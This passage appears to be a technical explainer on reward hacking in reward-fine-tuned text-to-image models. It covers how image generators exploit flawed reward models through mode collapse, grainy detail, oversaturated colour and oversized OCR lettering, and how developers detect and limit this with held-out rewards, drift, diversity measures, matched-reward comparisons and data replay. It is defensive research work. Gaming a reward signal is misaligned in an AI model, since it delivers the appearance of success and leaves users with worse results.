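# Limiting reward hacking in text-to-image models with original training data and low-rank adapters

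## How image models are trained on a reward, and how they exploit it

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train such a model on a huge collection of captioned images, most of them scraped from the web, and it learns to produce images roughly like those. It may still draw the wrong number of objects, give a person an extra limb, or produce a plausible picture that nobody much likes. Many developers therefore add a second stage, *reward fine-tuning*, in which an automatic scorer rates the model's images and further training adjusts the model to raise those ratings.

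This works up to a point, after which the ratings keep rising while the images stagnate or get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Developers can limit it with methods that need fairly few extra resources, such as continuing to train the model on captioned images at the same time, or keeping the pretrained weights fixed and training only a small addition to them. Why either should help depends on how these models generate images, where the ratings come from, and what happens when training maximises them.

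### From noise to an image

A diffusion model starts from an array of pure random noise and removes the noise a little at a time, typically over a few dozen steps. Write $x_T$ for the starting noise, $x_0$ for the finished image and $x_t$ for the half-cleaned array in between. At each step the network receives $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number $t$, and returns $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, an estimate of the noise still present. A common deterministic sampler, DDIM, then does two pieces of arithmetic:

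$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

The left-hand formula subtracts the estimated noise to get a guess at the finished image. The right-hand formula then mixes slightly less noise back in, and the two steps repeat. The early guesses are blurry, and the last one is the finished image.

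The network gets good at estimating noise by practising on real images to which the developers have added noise themselves, so that the right answer is known. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, give the standard training objective, the *denoising loss*. With the prompt written in, it reads:

$$L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c),\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; c,\; t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

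- $x_0$ is an image from the training data and $c$ is its caption.
- $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, the same size as the image.
- $t$ is a noise level, picked at random between 0 and $T$.
- $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mixture of image and noise. Since $\sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}$ and $\sigma_t$ grows with $t$, a small $t$ means a nearly clean image and a large $t$ means nearly pure noise.
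- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ stands for all its weights.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all those random choices, and the double bars measure the squared error.

Stable Diffusion works the same way, except that $x_0$ is a compressed version of the image, called a "latent", and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

Flow models, which include FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a simpler mixture of image and noise. In the notation of *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), time $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise), and the noised image lies on the straight line $(1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. The network predicts the direction of that line, the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, and the sampler uses this prediction to move from noise back to a clean image in small steps. Anyone with the noised image and the noise level can convert a noise prediction into a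 prediction of the clean image or the velocity, so *GeMPO* (2026) treats all three as equivalent. The term "denoising loss" therefore includes the velocity version.

This loss measures only how well the model fits its training images, whatever they are. It doesn't measure whether a picture is beautiful or follows the prompt the way a user would want, so training for those qualities requires another signal.

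### Where the score comes from

That signal usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, describe in detail how they built one. They took about 10,000 prompts from real users, each with four to nine generated images, and hired annotators to rate the images for faithfulness to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then rank them. After two months, they had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs of images with one ranked above the other.

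The reward model $r$ trains on the pairs. For a prompt $c$ with a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)$$

which is small when the preferred image scores well above the rejected one. Only the difference between two scores enters, so the absolute number has no meaning of its own.

ImageReward agreed with the human choice in 65.14% of the 6,399 comparisons that Xu and colleagues held back from training. Chance would give 50%, and CLIP, a general-purpose network for matching images to text, scored 54.82% on the same test. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and pairs of researchers 71.2%, so ImageReward is roughly as good as one more annotator. That is useful for choosing between two ordinary pictures, but it is a weak signal to optimise against for thousands of steps.

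The bigger problem is that a learned reward is accurate only within the distribution of its training data, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO*. The pairs in the loss above fix the scores only of images like those the annotators saw, which came from ordinary generators run by ordinary users. No annotator ranked thousands of pictures covered in shimmering grain, so the network has to extrapolate a score for such a picture. Extrapolated scores that are too low do no harm, but some will be too high, and optimising for high scores will push the image model towards the pictures that receive them.

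Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well reward models distinguish clean images from flawed ones. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair sharing a prompt, with visible artifacts in only one image. Human Preference Score (HPS), a widely used reward model, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, which is close to chance. An aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, scoring the flawed image higher in 118 pairs. ImageReward did best of the existing models at 68% (counting a tie as half), about the same as its accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

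Some rewards come from rules or narrow tools instead of preference models. An object detector can check whether the image contains the two dogs described in the prompt, and an optical character recognition (OCR) program can check whether a sign has the right text. These tools can be quite accurate about the one thing they check, but they don't measure anything else in the image, which makes them just as exploitable as preference models.

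### Two routes to a higher score

Reward fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and tries to raise the average reward of the model's own images:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\left[\,r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\right]$$

where $\text{sample}$ is the whole denoising loop. The two main ways of climbing this differ in what they need from the reward.

A reward model is itself a neural network, so one can calculate its gradient, which is how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, carries that calculation backwards from the score through the decoder and the denoising steps to the image model's weights, then adjusts the weights to raise the score. Going back through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory and works badly because the gradients explode over so many steps. Stopping early uses less memory and raises the score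 more. After fine-tuning on version 2 of the Human Preference Score, the full 50-step version raised the average score from 0.2695 to 0.3033, while a version that went back through only the last step reached 0.3467. ReFL, the training method in the ImageReward paper, also uses the reward's gradient, but at a randomly chosen late step.

Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, follow earlier work by Black and colleagues and treat denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step the model "acts" by drawing the next, slightly cleaner array $x_{t-1}$ from a probability distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. The reward arrives once, at the end. The update direction is

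$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

The trainer generates images, scores them, and makes each step that led to a high-scoring image more likely. In practice, it first subtracts the average reward from each score, so that below-average images become less likely, and it clips each update to keep the model close to the version that generated the images. GRPO, the variant used in most recent work, takes the average over a group of images for the same prompt.

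The formula requires steps with some randomness, since otherwise there is no probability to raise. In flow models, the steps are normally deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Flow-GRPO, the best-known method for these models, therefore replaces the deterministic sampler with an approximately equivalent random one.

Using the reward's gradient, Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. The gap was much smaller in Zhang and colleagues' large-scale comparison, where DRaFT converged in 8.4 hours and reinforcement learning in 12.1. Reinforcement learning is more general because it does not need a reward with a usable gradient, so the reward can be an OCR program or an object counter.

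Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient-based training is more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because it has direct access to the reward model's gradients. In their experiments, ReFL, a gradient-based method, raised the ImageReward score to 1.290, against 0.845 for reinforcement learning, yet human raters ranked reinforcement learning first of the five methods and ReFL fourth. This comparison is hard to interpret because ReFL reached a much higher reward. DRaFT, which is also gradient-based, is a fairer comparison because it scored 0.818, and raters ranked it below reinforcement learning too. But the reinforcement learning run also kept training on original image-text pairs and the DRaFT run did not, so the hypothesis remains plausible but untested. The OCR experiments below show that reinforcement learning does not prevent hacking.

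### Reward minus a penalty

Maximising $J$ alone gives the optimiser no reason to stay anywhere near the pretrained model. The standard repair subtracts a charge for moving away:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,c)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{pre}}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the distribution of images that the fine-tuned model produces for the prompt, $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model's distribution, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

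$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is asymmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. The objective above uses *reverse KL*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \Vert p_{\text{pre}})$, which averages over the fine-tuned model's images and becomes large when that model makes images the pretrained model would almost never make. *Forward KL*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{pre}} \Vert p_\theta)$, averages over the pretrained model's images and becomes large when the fine-tuned model has stopped making some of them.

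If a fine-tuned model produces only one tenth of its former range, in the former proportions, and nothing new, the reverse KL is $\log 10$, about 2.3, which a modest gain in reward could outweigh. The forward KL is infinite. A reverse-KL penalty is therefore better at preventing strange images than at preventing a loss of variety. Training on real images with the denoising loss is closer to minimizing forward KL, with the data in place of the pretrained model, because that loss is a reweighted bound on the likelihood of the data. In robot control, *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) compared the two directions and got better results with forward KL on tasks such as opening a door, though this is only suggestive for images.

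No one can compute the reverse KL between two distributions over images directly. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses the usual substitute, a sum of KL terms over the denoising steps. If both models take a random step with the same Gaussian spread, the KL for that step is the squared difference between their predictions times a known weight, as Wang and colleagues show for velocities in *StepX-OPD*.

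The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it is worth deriving because it explains most of what goes wrong. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and write out the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta} + \log p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid c) - \log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right]$$

The first two terms together are the logarithm of $p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid c)\exp(r(x,c)/\beta)$. Let $Z(c)$ be the total of that quantity over all images, so that dividing by it gives a proper distribution, $p^*$. The expression then becomes $\log Z(c) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \Vert p^*)$. Training cannot change $Z(c)$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best possible model is $p^*$ itself:

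$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid c)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) makes the same argument for the case $\beta = 1$. The optimum is the pretrained distribution with each image reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$.

Because the reward enters through an exponential, a small reward error can greatly change which images the model produces when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the pretrained model is 1,000 times more likely to produce a clean image than a grainy one, but the reward model mistakenly scores the grainy image one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, this error multiplies the grainy image's relative chances by $e$, about 2.7, so the clean image is still about 368 times more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same error multiplies them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the grainy image becomes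 about 22 times more likely than the clean one.

Letting $\beta$ shrink to zero concentrates the model's output on the highest-scoring images, so a model that draws one picture over and over is a correct solution to the problem the developers set. A large $\beta$ holds back good changes along with bad ones. He and colleagues object that the pretrained model is usually mediocre, so tying the new model to it slows learning and keeps rare but excellent images rare. No setting of $\beta$ avoids this trade-off, because the formula treats deserved and mistaken high scores the same way.

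### What hacking looks like

The crudest form of reward hacking is collapse. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but with more training the model converged on very similar high-scoring pictures regardless of the animal. To prevent this, the researchers tried randomly switching off up to 95% of the scorer's units during training (dropout), but the model still collapsed. They also tried a bonus for images that differed from each other, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and the pictures came out overly stylised.

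Noise and surplus detail are more common. Zhang and colleagues show ReFL and DRaFT models filling their images with intricate ornament and high-frequency noise, a fine grain on surfaces that should be smooth. In a related failure, a model that Clark and colleagues trained on a weighted mix of three rewards sometimes produced elaborate images even when the prompt called for a simple drawing. Detail had earned a higher score on most prompts, so the model also added it where it was wrong. This failure is easy to miss if one looks only at showpiece prompts.

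Different rewards produce different flaws. Hong and colleagues found that HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours, while object detectors and prompt-matching rewards led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward they tried, alone or in combination, also led to structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Their model, Janus-Pro, generates images piece by piece in sequence rather than by diffusion. Finding these errors in this kind of model too suggests that the weakness lies mostly in the rewards, but gives little evidence of how quickly a diffusion model would develop them.

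Reward hacking is easiest to see when a model is rewarded for legible text. In *GDRO*, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO, which raised its text score from an OCR program from 0.58 to 0.95 out of 1. The lettering became huge and perfectly straight, because the program reads large, upright letters most easily. It also crowded out the rest of the scene. Given a prompt for a map, the model drew a giant banner and no map. The OCR program gave only 0.50 to an image whose text was slanted but looked correct to a human.

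They then showed 20 sets of images to 21 people. Each set had one image from the original model, one from their method at an OCR score of 0.87, and two from Flow-GRPO, at scores of 0.87 and 0.95.

| Model (OCR score) | Share of votes for best overall quality |
|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 (0.58) | 33.10% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 8.09% |
| Tie among the three trained models | 7.14% |

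On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were for a tie among the three trained models. Raising the score from 0.87 to 0.95 therefore made almost no visible difference to the lettering, and it halved the votes for quality. The other two models both scored 0.87, yet people chose one nearly twice as often as the other.

Besides enlarging letters, a generator can raise its OCR reward by repeating them. *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024) trained a generator to draw single characters in a given style. The generator scattered many small copies of the same letter across the image, and the researchers had to add a penalty on the number of characters. In human evaluations reported by *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training Stable Diffusion 3 on OCR made images match the requested text better but look worse. Training it on PickScore, another preference model, improved the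 aesthetics but lowered the image quality.

Flaws of this kind can also appear on prompts unrelated to the reward. In *StepX-OPD*, Wang and colleagues studied models trained to imitate separate specialists for text, object placement and PickScore at once. On prompts that didn't ask for text, the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium painted words from the prompt into 21 images, while one of the models trained this way did so in 218. The text specialist is the likely cause, but these counts alone don't prove it.

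Developers use three main safeguards against reward hacking. *Replay* continues training with the denoising loss on image-text pairs from the pretraining data, or from similar data, so that the model keeps fitting real images while its reward rises. A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and, for each weight matrix, trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. This restricts the changes training can make and lets a user scale them down afterwards. The *frozen-model penalty* grows as the trained model's predictions move away from those of the original pretrained model, and is the practical form of the reverse-KL term.

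## How to tell reward hacking from real improvement

The target reward rises in much the same way during training whether the images are getting better or worse. Developers therefore need other measurements, each of which misses something. Automatic scores take little effort, so it makes sense to start with them and have people judge only the few models that pass. Before training starts, it is worth saving a few dozen of the pretrained model's images for each of a few hundred prompts, because several of the checks compare new images with those.

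### Rewards kept out of training

A *held-out reward* is a score that training does not use. If the target reward rises while the held-out reward falls, the model is probably exploiting the target reward. If both rise, the gain is more likely to be real, especially if the two rewards score images in different ways.

For example, Clark and colleagues trained one Stable Diffusion 1.4 model on version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPSv2) and another on PickScore, then scored both with HPSv2. They used DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT that backpropagates through only the last denoising step and uses extra noised copies of each image to reduce the variance of the gradient.

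| Training | HPSv2 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0.2695 | – |
| On HPSv2, with the benchmark's training prompts | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| On HPSv2, with prompts from another dataset | 0.3349 | 0.0654 |
| On PickScore | 0.2870 | 0.0175 |

Training on PickScore produced a gain of 0.0175, about a fifth of the 0.0841 gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Changing the prompts mattered much less, since the model trained on another dataset's prompts still achieved 78% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore depends on using HPSv2 as the training target.

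A gain of a fifth is large on this benchmark, because ordinary generators score close together. The PickScore-trained model beat both SDXL, a newer and larger model that scored 0.2773, and the best untuned model in the comparison, which scored 0.2786. The score of 0.3536 is more suspicious. It is far above any ordinary generator's score, so HPSv2 is probably extrapolating.

The other four fifths of the gain may not be hacking. PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on different people's judgments of different images, so training a model to suit one group wouldn't be expected to maximise the other group's score. The shared fifth may not be real improvement either, because both scorers are fine-tuned versions of OpenCLIP-H and may share errors that training can exploit. Clark and colleagues describe their models trained on HPSv2 and PickScore as overfit, with less diverse and less photorealistic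 images, even though PickScore training had raised the held-out HPSv2 score.

The example also makes the less useful comparison. Checking the HPSv2-trained model for hacking requires that model's PickScore. Clark and colleagues used this score to compare safeguards, and they call it an approximate measure of over-optimisation.

A good held-out reward measures something different from the reward used for training. Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores while training Janus-Pro on one reward at a time. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt, so a developer who checked only the aesthetic score would have missed the problem. Training on an object detector improved detection but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores.

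Listing the prompt's requirements and checking each separately gives a different kind of score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes an image that did well on HPSv3, a later preference model, and on superficial visual quality, but failed on prompt details and structure. This is one example from a paper that proposes such checklists, so it shows only that they can catch what a preference score misses.

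If the target is an average of several scores, each score can be checked separately without extra work. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained video models on the average of three scores. Their DanceGRPO baseline raised the average from 0.408 to 0.715, but its text-alignment score fell from 1.69 to 1.50. They treat this kind of trade-off as a sign of hacking.

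The evaluation prompts should also differ from the training prompts. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026), which introduces the RAM training method, reports the target reward on unseen prompts from the same benchmark, then checks image quality on DrawBench, an independent set of prompts. The second check can catch a model that does well on one type of prompt but adds stray lettering to images for other types.

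### What a score for single images misses

Suppose one model generates a thousand different zebras, another generates the same zebra a thousand times, and every image scores 0.9. The average and every other statistic of the scores will be the same for both models. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would still score each image separately. Detecting the repetition requires comparing images with each other.

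Some failures also show up only in comparison with the original model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates flaws that a checker can find in one image, such as unrequested garbled text, from unwanted shifts away from the base model. To check for those shifts, it compares the new image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt. One vivid sunset is unremarkable, but if every prompt now produces a more vivid picture than before, the model has probably learned to raise its reward by using more vivid colour.

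### Drift

*Drift* extends that comparison from pairs of images to whole sets. The usual measure is the Fréchet distance. A pretrained vision network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its features. For each set of images, one calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features, then combines them:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{pre}} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_\theta + \Sigma_{\text{pre}} - 2\left(\Sigma_{\text{pre}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_\theta\,\Sigma_{\text{pre}}^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

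The subscript $\theta$ refers to the fine-tuned model and "pre" to the pretrained one, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}})^2 + (\sigma_\theta-\sigma_{\text{pre}})^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The distance therefore grows if the typical image changes or the spread of images widens or narrows. A change that alters neither the mean nor the covariance does not affect the distance.

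The result depends heavily on the vision network. The traditional choice is Inception-v3, which learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the distance computed with it is called FID. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 paid participants whether images were real or generated, and collected 207,000 judgements. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet FID often gave better scores to an older type of generator. On photographs of faces, the regions that most influenced Inception's output were typically outside the face.

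Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, resolved the disagreement with the participants. But they judged the realism of single images, so the experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 measures lost variety better. Reporting both distances is a reasonable precaution.

In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) use each model to generate 64 images for each of 256 prompts, with the same 64 starting noises. For each prompt, they compute the distance from the pretrained model's images, then average over all prompts. They don't compare with real photographs because the pretrained model already differs from them, and that difference would obscure the effect of fine-tuning.

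Sixty-four images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for Inception's 2,048 features, and the error makes FID too large. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared two sets of real images from the same dataset, which should have an FID near zero, and still got about 8.1 with 10,000 images. Passaro and colleagues report averages from about 94 to 219 and warn that such values are meaningful only relative to one another.

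Even relative comparisons can be wrong. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the bias can differ between models and reverse their ranking, and that resizing or JPEG compression can also change the result. The comparison should therefore use the same number of images from every model, all at the same size and in the same file format. It also helps to measure the distance between two batches of the pretrained model's images, made from different starting noise, to learn how large it is when the model has not changed.

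A large drift alone is not evidence of hacking. The ideal reward-trained distribution from the previous section, $p^*$, equals the pretrained one only if every image the model makes earns the same reward, so in all other cases successful training has to move the distribution. Passaro and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which scored 0.63 on GenEval, a test of whether the requested objects appear in the requested arrangement. Reaching 0.95 means drawing many scenes differently, for example by putting a zebra on the correct side of a fire hydrant.

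Lee and Kim (2026) show in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that quality and distance can rise together without reward training. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps improves its ImageReward score but moves its images further from COCO, a standard set of photographs. To find out why, they split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space that sum to the total. About two thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. The same breakdown could help developers evaluate a reward-trained model, because they can judge whether simpler scenes are good or bad far more easily than they can judge a distance of 120.

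*DeRaDiff* (2026) uses FID to measure reward hacking, but it compares models known to be hacked with a fine-tuned model already considered healthy. Distance from a good fine-tuned model is much more informative than distance from the starting point, though developers seldom have one.

A measure of drift can also be hacked if it becomes a training target. Some methods train a generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in a fixed network's features. *AdvFD* (2026) reports that the distance can then improve much more slowly in other networks' features, and calls this "Fréchet hacking". Evaluation should therefore use networks that supplied none of the training signal. Passaro and colleagues exclude results from any network used in their training and from its close relatives.

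### Diversity

*Diversity* measures how much the images for one prompt differ from each other. Passaro and colleagues use DreamSim, a network trained so that its distances agree with human judgements of visual similarity. Let $z(x)$ be the DreamSim features of image $x$, scaled to length one. For two images $x$ and $x'$ drawn independently for the same prompt,

$$\mathrm{Div} = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[1 - z(x)^\top z(x')\right] = 1 - \lVert \mathbb{E}_x[z(x)] \rVert^2$$

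The product $z(x)^\top z(x')$ is 1 for identical images and smaller for different ones, so a model that repeats one image scores zero. The second form follows because the draws are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. With 64 images per prompt, the estimate averages over 2,016 pairs.

Passaro and colleagues show why a preference score cannot replace this measurement. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with RAM and used ImageReward as a held-out reward. In the first 30 training steps, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. On DrawBench, ImageReward rose from 0.86 to 1.03 and diversity fell from 0.274 to 0.186. ImageReward stayed above its starting value for the rest of training and diversity never came close to recovering, so anyone checking only the held-out reward would have judged the run a success.

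Training on more rewards does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. A version of another method, DiffusionNFT, trained on GenEval together with PickScore and related preference rewards, had the highest ImageReward in the comparison (1.481), but its diversity on the same prompts was 0.102, about a third of the original model's. A preference score used in training also can no longer serve as an independent check for reward hacking.

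The diversity number is also ambiguous. Suppose a model draws $k$ different images equally often, each a distance $d$ from the others. Two random draws differ with probability $1-1/k$, so the diversity is $d(1-1/k)$. A model that alternates between two images has diversity $d/2, half that of a model with an endless supply of images at the same spacing. A model with an endless supply of images $d/2$ apart also has diversity $d/2$, though users would find it very different from the alternating one. Looking at a grid of images for a few prompts quickly shows which kind of model it is.

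Some of the lost variety may also have been errors. If the pretrained model often puts the zebra on the wrong side, correcting that makes the images more alike. High diversity doesn't prove quality either, since a model can produce many different bad pictures. Diversity is most useful for comparing models that are equally good at the task.

### Comparing at the same reward

Drift usually grows and diversity usually falls as reward training continues, so the choice of checkpoint can determine which method looks safer. A safeguard that shrank every update to almost nothing would leave a model with little drift, intact diversity and no detectable hacking after 1,000 steps, but the model would also have learned almost nothing. Real safeguards can also slow learning, though less severely. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that a KL penalty towards the base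 model slows the growth of the reward.

The remedy is to compare methods at *matched reward*, meaning at checkpoints that have reached the same target reward, however many steps each one took. Passaro and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.96 on a text-rendering reward.
2. Train each method with three random seeds and the same computing budget.
3. Measure the target reward every 10 steps on the test prompts.
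4. For each seed, take the first checkpoint that reaches the threshold, and measure drift and diversity there.
5. Count a method as reaching the threshold only if all three seeds do.

Step 5 matters for their own results. They trained RAM on text rendering with five strengths of the frozen-model penalty. The strongest setting had the lowest drift, with an FID of 121.7 against 136.8 for the next strongest. But it did not reach a reward of 0.96 on every seed, and its average was 0.95. Some of the difference in drift may come from stopping at a lower reward, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

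The *GDRO* vote in the previous section followed the same principle, since it compared two trained models at the same OCR score.

Matching is rarely exact. The first checkpoint over a threshold may have crossed it by chance, and reusing the test prompts to choose the checkpoint makes this more likely. One method jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between checkpoints, so Passaro and colleagues had to evaluate it at 0.94. In their image experiment, Ye and colleagues compared their own method at an OCR score of 0.823 with two baselines at about 0.845, a small difference that favours their method. Plotting drift and diversity against reward over several thresholds would make such gaps easier to judge.

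### Blind human votes

Human votes come closest to directly measuring what the reward is meant to approximate. In a blind vote, people compare unlabeled images from two models for the same prompt, shown in random order, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Votes are slow to collect, so it makes sense to hold them last, on checkpoints with matched reward.

Ye and colleagues gathered about 9,600 such comparisons of videos, and voters preferred their own method, DDRL, overall. However, about half of the fifteen voters were co-authors of the paper. Random order hides which method made each video, but a co-author familiar with one baseline's oversaturated colours can probably recognise them. Outside voters would make the result more convincing.

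The number of votes matters too. If people really prefer one model 55% of the time, it takes about 400 independent votes for that five-point lead over 50% to equal two standard errors. Votes on the same few images provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes, because one unusually good or bad image affects every vote on it.

Like a reward model, a person who sees only one image from each model can't judge variety, so a model that always draws the same perfect zebra would win every time. Showing several images per model should help, but Stein and colleagues point out that people can then judge the whole set by a single image. Asking them separately about the variety in a grid of images would at least direct their attention to it.

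### The denoising loss on real images

Developers can also monitor the denoising loss on captioned real images outside the training set. This requires no reward model, voters or image generation. The pretrained and fine-tuned models should be tested on the same images, noise levels and noise, so any difference in loss comes from their weights. A rising loss means the model is getting worse at reconstructing real images, including kinds of image it may have stopped producing.

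Ye and colleagues suggest that if a checkpoint's denoising loss has risen by more than 10%, "its outputs are mostly hacked". They also mention a steep rise in the reward or a sharp fall in its standard deviation as possible signals. They present all three tentatively and say they have yet to find a reliable automatic detector.

The 10% figure is a rule of thumb from one team, whose experiments were mainly on video. The team does not report how often the rule raises a false alarm or misses a hacked model. Two of the team's models, trained in different ways to comparable rewards, had losses of 0.119 and 0.121, a difference of less than 2%, so a 10% rise would be large by comparison.

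The threshold may not apply to other models. In a flow model, an error in the implied noise corresponds to a velocity error $1/(1-t)$ times as large, so the velocity loss gives more weight to high noise levels. The same damage can therefore raise the noise loss by 10% and the velocity loss by a different amount. Part of the loss is also unavoidable, because a noised image never fully determines the noise in it. A developer can calibrate the threshold by recording the loss at several checkpoints of a run without safeguards and noting where people begin to prefer the original model.

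The loss can be misleading in both directions. A model that has learned a style its users want may fit ordinary web photographs less well, which raises the loss without any hacking. A model can also remain good at cleaning up noised photographs but produce bad images from scratch, because its own half-finished images may look nothing like noised photographs. Replay trains the model to keep this loss low, so a low loss is partly a result of the training objective, and the evidence against hacking has to come from the other measurements.

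## Mixing original image-text pairs into gradient-based reward training

The most direct way to stop the denoising loss on real images from rising during reward training is to keep minimising it. Developers have used this kind of replay since some of the first reward fine-tuning experiments in 2023, although many later versions of the same methods leave it out. The early work also includes one of the few comparisons of training with and without the real images.

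### Rewards as weights on generated images

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to get colours, counts and backgrounds right in prompts such as "two green dogs on the table". They generated 27,528 images, had people mark each one as good or bad, and trained a reward model to predict those marks as a number between 0 and 1. They then fine-tuned the image model with this loss:

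$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{model}}}\left[-r(x,c)\,\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{model}}$ is a fixed set of images from the original model and $D_{\text{pre}}$ is a set of real captioned images. A diffusion model's $\log p_\theta$ is not available directly, so the denoising loss takes its place. The first term trains the model to imitate the images in $D_{\text{model}}$, with more weight on those with higher rewards. The second term is replay of $D_{\text{pre}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The reward acts only as a weight, so this method does not use the reward model's gradient.

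The generated set had only about 39,000 images, and Lee and colleagues expected the model to overfit to its limited variety. Training ran for 10,000 updates, each with 256 generated and 256 real images. It therefore used each generated image about 65 times and each of the 625,000 real images about four times.

They added the kinds of data one at a time to find out what each contributed. FID here is the distance from COCO photographs, so lower is better. The reward is the average on 120 test prompts.

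| Images used in fine-tuning | FID | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled generated images | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus real images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

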